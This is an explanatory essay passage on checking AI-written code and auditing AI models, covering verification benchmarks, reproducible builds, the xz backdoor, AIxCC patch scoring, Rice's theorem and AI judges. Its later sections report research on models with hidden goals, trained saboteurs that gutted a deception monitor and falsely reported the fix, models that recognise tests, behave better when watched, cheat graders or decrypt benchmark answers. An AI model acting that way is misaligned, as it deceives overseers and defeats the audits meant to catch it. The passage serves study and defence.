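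### Can AI systems write parts that fit together?

Early results were very poor. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write contracts that let Dafny verify a whole program, using 400 programs of two to five functions each. On the 300 programs in which each function passes its result to the next, the best model succeeded on 2%, even with eight attempts per program. In earlier tests on single functions, models had succeeded more than 58% of the time.

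One weak contract can prevent an entire chain from being verified. If a model specifies that a sorting function keeps the same elements but not that it puts them in order, Dafny cannot prove the precondition of the binary search that follows, even though the sorting code is correct. In the first version of their study, Xu and colleagues attributed 39% of the failures to fragile specifications like this.

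The low scores partly reflect how the researchers ran the test. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4 verified only 3.3% of the programs in eight attempts. The same model had produced a verified program in 47% of cases when the researchers used it to create the benchmark. There it translated programs from Python piece by piece, Dafny checked each piece, and the model could revise the result up to ten times. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but feedback from the verifier evidently helped a great deal.

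Newer systems usually get that feedback. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote contracts and proof hints that verified 98.2% of 110 Dafny programs, though the programs were only moderately complex. *ConVer* (2026) had models write a contract for each function of a C program and revise the contracts after failed checks. It verified 82% to 96% of 45 programs, depending on the model, but only 46% to 62% of a harder set.

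AI systems also do well when the contracts already exist. The best system that Yang and colleagues tested completed more than 80% of its proof tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project in which AI translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean, with a proof that each translation was equivalent to the original. Most statements depend on earlier ones. When a model had to translate a statement and all its dependencies at once, it never succeeded if there were more than nine. The developers then gave it the earlier translations as finished parts, so it only had to work on one new statement at a time. Models completed 97% of the statements without help. People spent about 15 hours solving six of the remaining 39, and the models did the rest.

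Ye and colleagues set a harder test with 43 projects in Lean. People had set the interfaces and specifications in advance, and an agent had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. That is still far better than the 100-component calculation would suggest. The average project had 63 specifications, and if failures were independent, the agent would finish a project of that size about once in 5,000 tries. But many specifications in a project depended on the same few invariants, so when the agent missed those, it usually failed many specifications at once. Stronger models have come out since.

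In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that was slower but easier to prove correct. The new code met every specification because none of them covered speed. Contracts can also conflict, so that a program could satisfy any one of them but not all. Ye and colleagues let agents report such conflicts by proving that no program could meet the whole set.

Most software has no formal contracts, so its parts rely on unwritten assumptions. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) examined 336 pieces of code from two leading models and 43 real AI-written projects for changes that are fine by themselves but don't fit the rest of the project. For example, new code may read a setting that the project never defines, or expect a field called `username` when another file calls it `user_name`. A new page on a website may lack the login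 check that protects similar pages. Type checkers, tests and security scanners missed the vast majority of these problems.

Mothukuri and Parizi's own tools find them by comparing files across the project, for example by checking the settings the code reads against those the configuration defines. These tools can make mistakes too. One relies on a Python package having the same name in the code as in the public package index, but the popular package PyYAML appears in code as `yaml`.

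## What others need in order to check a result again

Most people who rely on a check did not run it themselves. They download a program along with a claim that it passed some tests or that a proof covers it. The fourth premise, that people use what the checker examined, then depends on whether they have downloaded the same file. A stranger who wants to confirm this and repeat the check needs five things:

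| What she needs | What she does with it |
|---|---|
| The source code | Reads it and compiles it again |
| The specification | Finds out what the check was supposed to establish |
| The tests and expected outputs, or the proof | Runs the check again |
| The exact versions and settings of the compiler, libraries and checker | Avoids differences that have nothing to do with the program |
| A fingerprint of the file that passed | Confirms that she has the same file |

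Someone checking the result again doesn't need the AI model that wrote the program. Running the model again would probably produce a different program, and the check works the same way no matter who or what wrote the program.

The usual fingerprint is a *cryptographic hash*, a short number computed from a file's contents by a fixed, public method. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

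If the hash differs, the old test results and proofs no longer apply automatically. The change may be harmless, such as a corrected spelling in an error message, but somebody has to check again to find out. Updating a library that the program loads while running can change what the program does without changing the program's hash, so the certificate has to include the hashes of those libraries too. However, a proof that relies only on a library's contract still holds if the new version meets the same contract.

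Someone who uses a trained model over the internet usually has no file to hash, so she can't tell whether the model answering her today is the one that passed an evaluation last month.

### Rebuilding a program from its source

Reviewers usually read source code, but users download a compiled file. An attacker who alters the compiled file leaves the source looking innocent. *Reproducible builds* let outsiders detect this. *Lila* (2026), a paper about a tool for monitoring them, defines the aim as getting identical files, bit for bit, whenever anyone compiles the same source in the same software environment. The procedure has five steps:

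1. The developer publishes the source and a list of the exact tools, libraries and settings she used.
2. She removes anything that would make two builds differ, such as the time of compilation, which many tools write into the file.
3. She compiles the program and publishes the file with its hash.
4. A stranger sets up the same environment on his own machine and compiles the source.
5. He compares his hash with hers.

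If two machines build the same source code and the hashes of the resulting files match, the file came from that source, unless the same corrupt tool affected both machines. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with the file, or the developer may just have overlooked a timestamp that changes with each build.

Rebuilding protects users only when someone independent does it and the users' software acts on the result, for example by refusing to install a file that doesn't match. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) found very few independent parties rebuilding software. Independent rebuilding is also often impossible. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of sampled packages it could verify ranged from 25% to 80% across several software ecosystems. Outsiders need a lasting record of how the developer built each package. Debian, Arch Linux and Nix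 keep these records centrally, and the paper suggests that automated build services elsewhere should embed the record in each package.

### A trap that the source code doesn't show

Matching hashes prove little if everyone who rebuilds a program uses the same corrupt compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this danger in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers often use one version of a compiler to compile the next. Suppose an attacker adds two pieces of code to a compiler. The first inserts a secret password whenever the compiler compiles the system's login program. The second inserts both pieces into the new compiler whenever the compiler compiles its own source. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes both pieces from the source.

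Anyone who now reads the source of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But the compiled compiler puts the trap back whenever it compiles either program, and everyone who rebuilds them with that compiler gets the same hash.

In 2005, David A. Wheeler proposed an answer he called *diverse double-compiling*, which needs a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose that the suspect compiler, A, produces an exact copy of itself when it compiles its own source.

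1. The tester uses the second compiler to compile A's source. The result, B, has different machine code from A, but should behave as the source prescribes.
2. She uses B to compile A's source again, which produces C.
3. She compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and B behave identically, so they produce the same file from the same source, and C is an exact copy of A. If A contains a trap that is missing from its source, C will lack the trap and differ from A. Wheeler later used the method to check the GCC compiler, with Intel's as the second compiler.

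The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it compiles this one program correctly and doesn't contain the same trap. This kind of independence is easier to achieve than the kind N-version programming needs, because the same trap is very unlikely to appear in two unrelated compilers by accident. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source to find any trap in it.

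### What signed build records show

Someone who can't rebuild a program may still want to know where it came from. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for signed build records. The service that compiles a program signs a record of the file's hash, its source repository and the build process. An attacker who uploads an impostor package cannot produce a signed record that points to the real project's repository.

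In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files with valid signed records under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026) explains how this happened. The attackers proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured automatic job ran their code with the project's own permissions. The code planted malicious files in a cache. When the release process later reused that cache, the planted code stole a temporary credential from memory and published the packages. The records accurately named TanStack's repository and its usual release process.

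The records that npm, the JavaScript package registry, provides by default reach only Level 2, though several news reports described the records in this attack as Level 3. Level 3 requires the build service to keep builds from affecting one another, which would have blocked the attack. An independent party who rebuilt the packages on separate machines would also have avoided the planted files. Both runs of the release process that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem, but standard tools for checking the records miss this warning sign because they don't check whether the run succeeded.

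Even at Level 3, a record is evidence only of where a file came from and how the service built it, so the last-element program could have a perfect record.

### A backdoor in public code

Many Linux systems include xz, a set of open-source compression tools. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes to the project and gradually gained the authority to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux systems through the remote login service.

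Jia Tan had put the malicious code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The script that started extracting it was only in the release archive, which Linux distributors commonly compile. Anyone could have compared the archive with the repository, but nobody reported the backdoor for about five weeks. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He made it public on 29 March, before most stable Linux releases had adopted the affected versions.

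Reproducible builds would not have exposed the backdoor, because anyone who compiled the release archive would have got the same malicious file. Freund could trace the slow logins to their cause because the code was public, but public access had not ensured that anyone would check it.

### Public tests and secret tests

OpenAI could find the unfair tests in SWE-bench because the tests were public, but models can also learn public tests during training. Secret tests are harder to learn, but outsiders can't tell whether they are fair. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI companies now advertise scores on benchmarks that nobody else can inspect. For example, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark without disclosing its contents or how it was vetted.

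One compromise is to keep the tests secret until the results are in and then publish them. Outsiders can then find mistakes, though perhaps too late to change a decision, and the organiser needs new tests next time. The organiser can publish a hash of the tests beforehand to show that nobody altered them after seeing the results.

Testers can also keep replacing the tests. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems with their release dates, so testers can choose ones released after a model's training data ends. This requires a steady supply of new problems, and scores from different months may not be comparable if the difficulty changes.

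If an outside body holds the tests, it can inspect them for unfairness without showing them to the people whose programs it tests. Everyone else then has to trust that body's competence and honesty.

A machine-checked proof avoids the conflict. Knowing the theorem in advance doesn't help an author cheat, because a sound checker accepts only a valid proof. Some tests come close to this, such as Freivalds' check of a matrix product, where the method is public but the tester picks her random column only after she receives the answer. Property-based testing can work the same way if the tester publishes the rules and the input generator but draws the inputs after the author submits a solution. These methods work only for requirements that somebody can write down precisely, so many benchmarks will still need secret tests or tests that models may have seen.

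In November 2026, Ganhotra proposed a norm that every leaderboard for those benchmarks should have an audit trail. Whoever publishes a score would also report how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks were removed, what unstated details the tests require, what was done to limit leaks and how much uncertainty remains. They would also give a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. He wants companies to follow the same norm for their internal benchmarks.

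The proposal would clearly help with public benchmarks. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task when it audited SWE-bench Pro, so others can't exclude the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. The proposal would help less with internal benchmarks, because the audit trail would be the company's own account and outsiders still couldn't check it against the tests.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge checked patches

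DARPA, the US military's research agency, used delayed release in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them new variations on old faults, which made it less likely that a model had memorised the fix. They also kept the choice of programs secret until the final began.

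DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) describes how the organisers checked each patch:

1. They applied the patch and compiled the program.
2. They ran all the functional tests they had, which could include secret ones they had written themselves.
3. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on inputs that had crashed the original, using inputs from every team as well as their own.
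4. They reviewed the patches again after the round.

A patch could not alter the tests or the fuzz harness. Testing patches against every team's crashing inputs made it harder to succeed by blocking a single attack, as the plexus-utils developers had done in 2016. Trail of Bits, which later came second, also wrote in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) that the rule rewarded patches that removed the cause of a vulnerability.

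DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, but Zhang, Park and colleagues counted 25 in *SoK* (2026), a later study of the competition.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planted vulnerabilities to two simpler agents and had experts review the patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. The experts judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong, and 26 of the other's 57. One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others dealt with an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions instead of fixing the cause. Some finalists had lower error rates, including Team Atlanta, which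 won, at 16% and Trail of Bits at 21%. The more accurate systems tended to test patches on several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch.

Newer models made fewer mistakes but still made some. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a test of ten combinations of models and agent software from February 2026 on the same 63 vulnerabilities. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 vulnerabilities correctly, but about a fifth of its patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Across all ten combinations, 145 patches passed the checks but were wrong, most often because they changed the program's normal behaviour. When a model chose among patches from three agents, the result was usually at least as good as the best single agent's.

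Other researchers could not yet check those judgements case by case. When Team Atlanta published its results, it was still waiting to release the details, because they reveal information about the competition's challenges.

### What others have built on the competition

DARPA released four of the seven systems in August 2025, on the day it announced the winner. AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* now offers all seven, along with the challenges, the scoring software and SHERPA, a tool that writes fuzz harnesses. DARPA planned to release the challenges and data after the systems, because the developers of the affected programs first had to hear about the real vulnerabilities.

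Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that most outsiders still could not use the systems more than six months after their source code was published. All seven had been written for the competition's cloud service, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not analyse a new program without its original cloud setup.

Chin and colleagues built a shared framework, OSS-CRS, that runs such systems on a single machine and lets them exchange crashing inputs and patches. Each of the first four components took one to about four person-days to adapt. By August 2026 they had adapted parts of all seven systems, according to a USENIX abstract (2026). Using Team Atlanta's system, they found seven previously unknown bugs in six open-source projects. Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security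 Foundation, an industry group, had adopted OSS-CRS in April.

Researchers have also reused the challenges. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) compares designs for patching agents on some of the Java challenges. OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026) describe CRSBench, a benchmark that combines challenges from the competition with others that Team Atlanta wrote. The competition's challenges are now public, so newer models may have been trained on them.

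## What automated audit cannot decide

Publishing the code, tests and proofs lets other people repeat an audit, but they face the same limits as the first auditor. No general method can answer certain questions about programs, and experts disagree about the answers to others. Trained models are even harder to audit because they usually have neither a precise specification nor a proof.

### Rice's theorem

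No automatic auditor can correctly report, for every program, whether the program is correct. This follows from Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always report correctly whether it has the property.

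Returning the largest number in every non-empty list is one such property. Suppose an auditor could always recognise it. Someone could then take any program M and any input w, and write this:

```
def suspect(xs):
    run(M, w)             # may never finish
    return largest(xs)    # a correct program
```

If M finishes on w, `suspect` then returns the largest number, so it is correct. If M runs forever, `suspect` never returns anything, so it is incorrect. The auditor's verdict on `suspect` would therefore reveal whether M finishes on w. Deciding this for every M and w is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it.

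Turing's argument starts with the assumption that a halting tester exists. A programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes another program's text and runs the tester to check whether that program would finish if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the tester outputs yes and stops if it outputs no. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the tester is wrong.

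The same construction works for every other non-trivial property. A program that never finishes either has the property or lacks it, and the last line of `suspect` can call a program for which the opposite is true.

The theorem shows only that no single method can settle every case. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the loop-invariant proof that `largest` is correct. It also doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it mentions a forbidden function. An auditor can also check whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps.

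Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers either, because their memory is finite and an auditor could in principle examine every state. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states. Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components in a system, which soon makes a complete search impossible in practice.

An auditor can pass only the programs it has shown to be correct and refuse the rest, as the Linux kernel does with eBPF programs. Many tools of this type use *abstraction*, which means ignoring some detail to make the analysis manageable. They never pass a faulty program if they are sound, but they raise false alarms about correct ones. Some tools use each false alarm to decide which detail to restore. According to Donaldson, this is great when it works, but the tool may keep restoring detail forever without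 reaching a proof.

Another option is to restrict the language, for example by requiring every loop to have a limit fixed before it starts. Every program then finishes, but it may still be very hard to tell whether it is correct. For instance, a program can easily check whether the whole numbers it receives are a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and it always finishes, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that it never finds one.

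The auditor can also require the author to find a proof, which can be a lot of work even with AI help. Donaldson cites a study of large verification projects suggesting that proof length grows with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. With all three responses, Rice's theorem leads to rejected programs and extra work, but it never forces an auditor to accept a faulty program.

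### Requirements nobody wrote down

An auditor can't check a program against a requirement that exists only in the user's head, but it can help the user state it. It can find two outputs that the specification allows for the same input, as DafnyCert does, and ask the user which one she wants. For the largest-number program, this would soon show that the specification allows different outputs for an empty list. It would not help the user who wanted the biggest movement, but she might notice the mistake if the auditor showed her a few example inputs and outputs.

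For some work, even a user who sees the result can't say exactly what would make it good. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. It cites an experiment on AI research, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

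The experiment used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question and had six days and $3,000 of model credit to write their own paper. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

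The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. These reviewers never recommended acceptance, which was the right verdict here, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record.

Human experts' judgments are not very consistent either. NeurIPS ran experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which two separate committees reviewed the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. An automatic reviewer can't agree with both committees on the papers they decided differently.

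The experiment is good evidence that these agents could not yet do this kind of research, but weak evidence that the gap is growing, because it covers only two papers and doesn't follow performance over time. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have come out since.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends evaluating agents on long, messy tasks by studying a few attempts closely. Researchers would publish the agent's logs and costs and record every time a person intervened. In the first such experiment, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, with one avoidable manual intervention. This approach can reveal problems that no test was designed to catch, but it takes a lot of expert time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers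 because grading took experts days.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an auditor that knows exactly what to look for will make mistakes, and their effect depends on how common faults are. Suppose 1% of solutions are faulty. An auditor catches 90% of the faulty ones, but also raises false alarms about 5% of the correct ones. For a million solutions, the results are:

| | Faulty | Correct | Total |
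|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Pass | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,000 of the 58,500 alarms, or about 15%, are real. About 0.1% of the solutions that pass are faulty, so a pass is much more reliable than an alarm. If each alarm takes half an hour, investigating them all will occupy about 16 people for a year, and the 1,000 faulty solutions that passed will already be in use.

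Alarms become less reliable as the solutions improve. If only 0.1% of solutions are faulty, the same auditor raises 50,850 alarms, and fewer than one in fifty identifies a real fault. People who keep investigating false alarms may stop checking them properly.

When few solutions are faulty, reducing false alarms increases the share of alarms that are real more than catching extra faults does. Suppose 1% of solutions are faulty and an auditor catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Catching 95% of the faulty solutions raises the share of real alarms only to 16%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% instead raises it to 65%. An auditor can often reduce false alarms by reporting a fault only when it has an input on which the solution fails, as in the audit of AtCoder submissions. This works only if the auditor has a reliable source of correct answers.

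A second auditor could catch some of the 1,000 faulty solutions that passed, unless it misses the same ones. The figure of 1,000 also applies only if nobody is trying to get a faulty solution through. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

In Rajan's audit of the DeepSWE leaderboard, 542 of 1,344 passing patches behaved differently from the reference solution on a stated requirement. Two AI models both judged 47 of these wrong. A stricter review, also by a model, confirmed only 12 of the 47 as wrong, judged 20 harmless and was unsure about the other 15.

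The true share of faulty solutions is often unknown too. Rajan confirmed that 0.9% of the patches were wrong, but he reports that another audit tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models, attempts and rules for confirming a fault, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, estimates of how many alarms are real would differ greatly depending on which figure was used.

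### AI models as judges

When no program can check an answer, developers increasingly ask a language model to judge it. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better, roughly as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that AI judges tended to favour longer answers and whichever answer came first, and possibly their own. Asking the judge again with the order reversed helps expose the preference for the first answer.

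It is easier for an AI judge to agree with people about which answer they prefer than to predict what code will do. Rajan's AI judge was wrong in about half of its checkable verdicts on new tests. When he first discarded every test that failed on the correct patch, the judge was still wrong in 16 of 42 verdicts. In all 16, the test passed on both the correct patch and the wrong one, so it did not block the wrong patch.

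Agreement between two AI judges can overstate their consistency because some of it happens by chance. Two models reviewed the 169 patches in Rajan's training data that behaved differently from the correct fix. They agreed on whether a patch was wrong 79% of the time, but would have agreed about half the time by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible, which gives 0.58 here (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The number of patches counted as wrong is 56 if both models must call a patch wrong, and 92 if one is enough.

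A judge's verdict can also depend on things unrelated to the question. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. In one comparison, all the conversations were real, but every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The wording of the question also mattered, and a wording that worked well for one judge could do little better than chance for another. Judges showed little sign of favouring conversations from their own model family.

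Tools can make a judge more reliable. Rajan had already run each patch, so his reviewers knew whether it behaved differently and only had to decide whether the difference mattered. But tools can also fail. One of Rajan's scripts dropped the parts of a patch it couldn't apply and ran the tests anyway, without reporting an error. He recommends that such a script stop if it can't apply the whole patch.

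### Auditing a trained model

When the solution is itself an AI model, an auditor usually has no specification to check it against. Developers may want the model to be honest and not to sabotage their work, but nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. The model consists of billions of numbers set by training, so auditors can't read it the way they read source code. Instead, they talk to the model, observe what it does and sometimes examine its internal activity.

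Researchers measure how well audits work with *auditing games*, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or bad habit and another tries to find it. In an early game, three of four human teams succeeded. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game and found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but running many copies and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

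Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour a researcher describes, and in 88% of runs its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The other looks for any worrying behaviour by holding hundreds of conversations at once. It found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, lets others run this kind of search. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools the target model needs. A judge model then scores the conversation for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

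*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It includes 56 models, each taught one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. There are four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

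With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many opening passages and gave the agent the target's continuations, which often revealed what the target had learned. The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across all the tools, the rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of targets and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool gave more than a tiny improvement.

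Some tools made the agent perform worse. One adjusted the target's internal activity to make it more honest, but the target then often reported faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The agent also failed to use good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler version of the best tool, the agent never used that version.

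These success rates don't measure how often an audit would find a problem in a new commercial model. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger investigator might do better. But researchers had implanted each behaviour deliberately, which may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops by accident during training.

### Three saboteurs and a lost warning

Anthropic also tested its pre-release auditing procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 simulated conversations, and a human auditor who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results.

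The auditor identified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a program that monitored AI systems for deception. It emptied the program's list of suspicious phrases and reported that the problem was fixed. Averaging scores across thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid cases like this. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

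The two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. All three saboteurs would have stood out in the average scores if they had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, which made the test easier.

One AI system refused when a simulated employee demanded that it release a model without permission. It had considered whether the request was a test, and reasoned that refusing might earn trust and give it more freedom to commit sabotage later.

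### Models that recognise a test

An audit of a trained model assumes that the model will behave in real use as it does in the audit. This assumption is part of the fourth premise, which requires people to use a solution under the conditions the check assumed. If the model can recognise an audit and behaves better during it, the result will be too favourable.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, an audit of 1,000 tests will find about two cases of misbehaviour instead of 20. Running 10,000 tests will find about 20 cases, which is still only 0.2%, so adding tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. An audit can also overestimate misbehaviour, since a model may behave worse if it believes its actions have no consequences.

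Models are already quite good at telling tests from real use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 conversations, some from tests and some from real users. They scored each model on the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

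Developers often check whether a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in tests and in real use, but warns that a model that never makes them may still recognise tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

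Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect from a model's internal activity when it recognised a test. They trained a model to print the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised one, without mentioning this in its reasoning. None of the three types of detection method reliably predicted when the symbol would appear. This is discouraging because the model relied on obvious clues. In one setup, it printed the symbol for 99.7% of questions from a well-known multiple-choice exam, but for only 5.0% of the harmful requests in a safety test.

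Recognising a test can also help a model cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Studies differ on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because some tasks could be both safer and easier to recognise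 as tests. In one case, a model suspected a test, decided the testers probably wanted it to carry out a dangerous instruction, and did so.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This is more direct evidence because only one line differed, but peralice tested a single task over a couple of days and calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grader had a flaw, despite cheating very little on most tasks designed to catch it.

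In 43% of audit conversations, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in the model's internal activity that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company didn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for the better. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

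### Making an audit look real

One remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a model that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that look implausible for rewriting. It also revised the instructions for many of the test situations. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47.3%. But some models then missed the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, so a lower rate of misbehaviour did not always mean that they had detected an opportunity and not taken it.

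In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real codebases and the instructions and tools that real coding agents receive. They showed a judge pairs of conversations, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was real. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The judge chose the audit in 4.6% of pairs when the auditor worked without these resources and 32.8% when it had them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits, though it might still have recognised many of them as audits.

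Some situations look like tests no matter how carefully the auditor prepares them. When Kissane and colleagues simulated a model discovering that it was about to be shut down, the judge almost never mistook the audit for real use. Rewriting the scenario and adding real materials raised that rate only to 19.3%. The judge was also suspicious of real conversations in which users made harmful requests. Auditors therefore find it hardest to disguise tests of the rare, high-stakes situations they worry about most.

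*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model's responses so often included statements that it was being tested.

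## Who can certify, and who answers for mistakes

An evaluator who can't reach a verdict on an AI model can decline to give one, but somebody still has to decide whether to release the model and answer for the consequences. With ordinary software, too, even when every test is sound, somebody has to choose the tester, decide what she may see and pick the standard the program must meet. If the program later injures a person, a court may have to decide who pays. Passing a test doesn't settle these questions, because they depend on people's duties to one another as well as on what the program does.

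### When a tool replaces a human check

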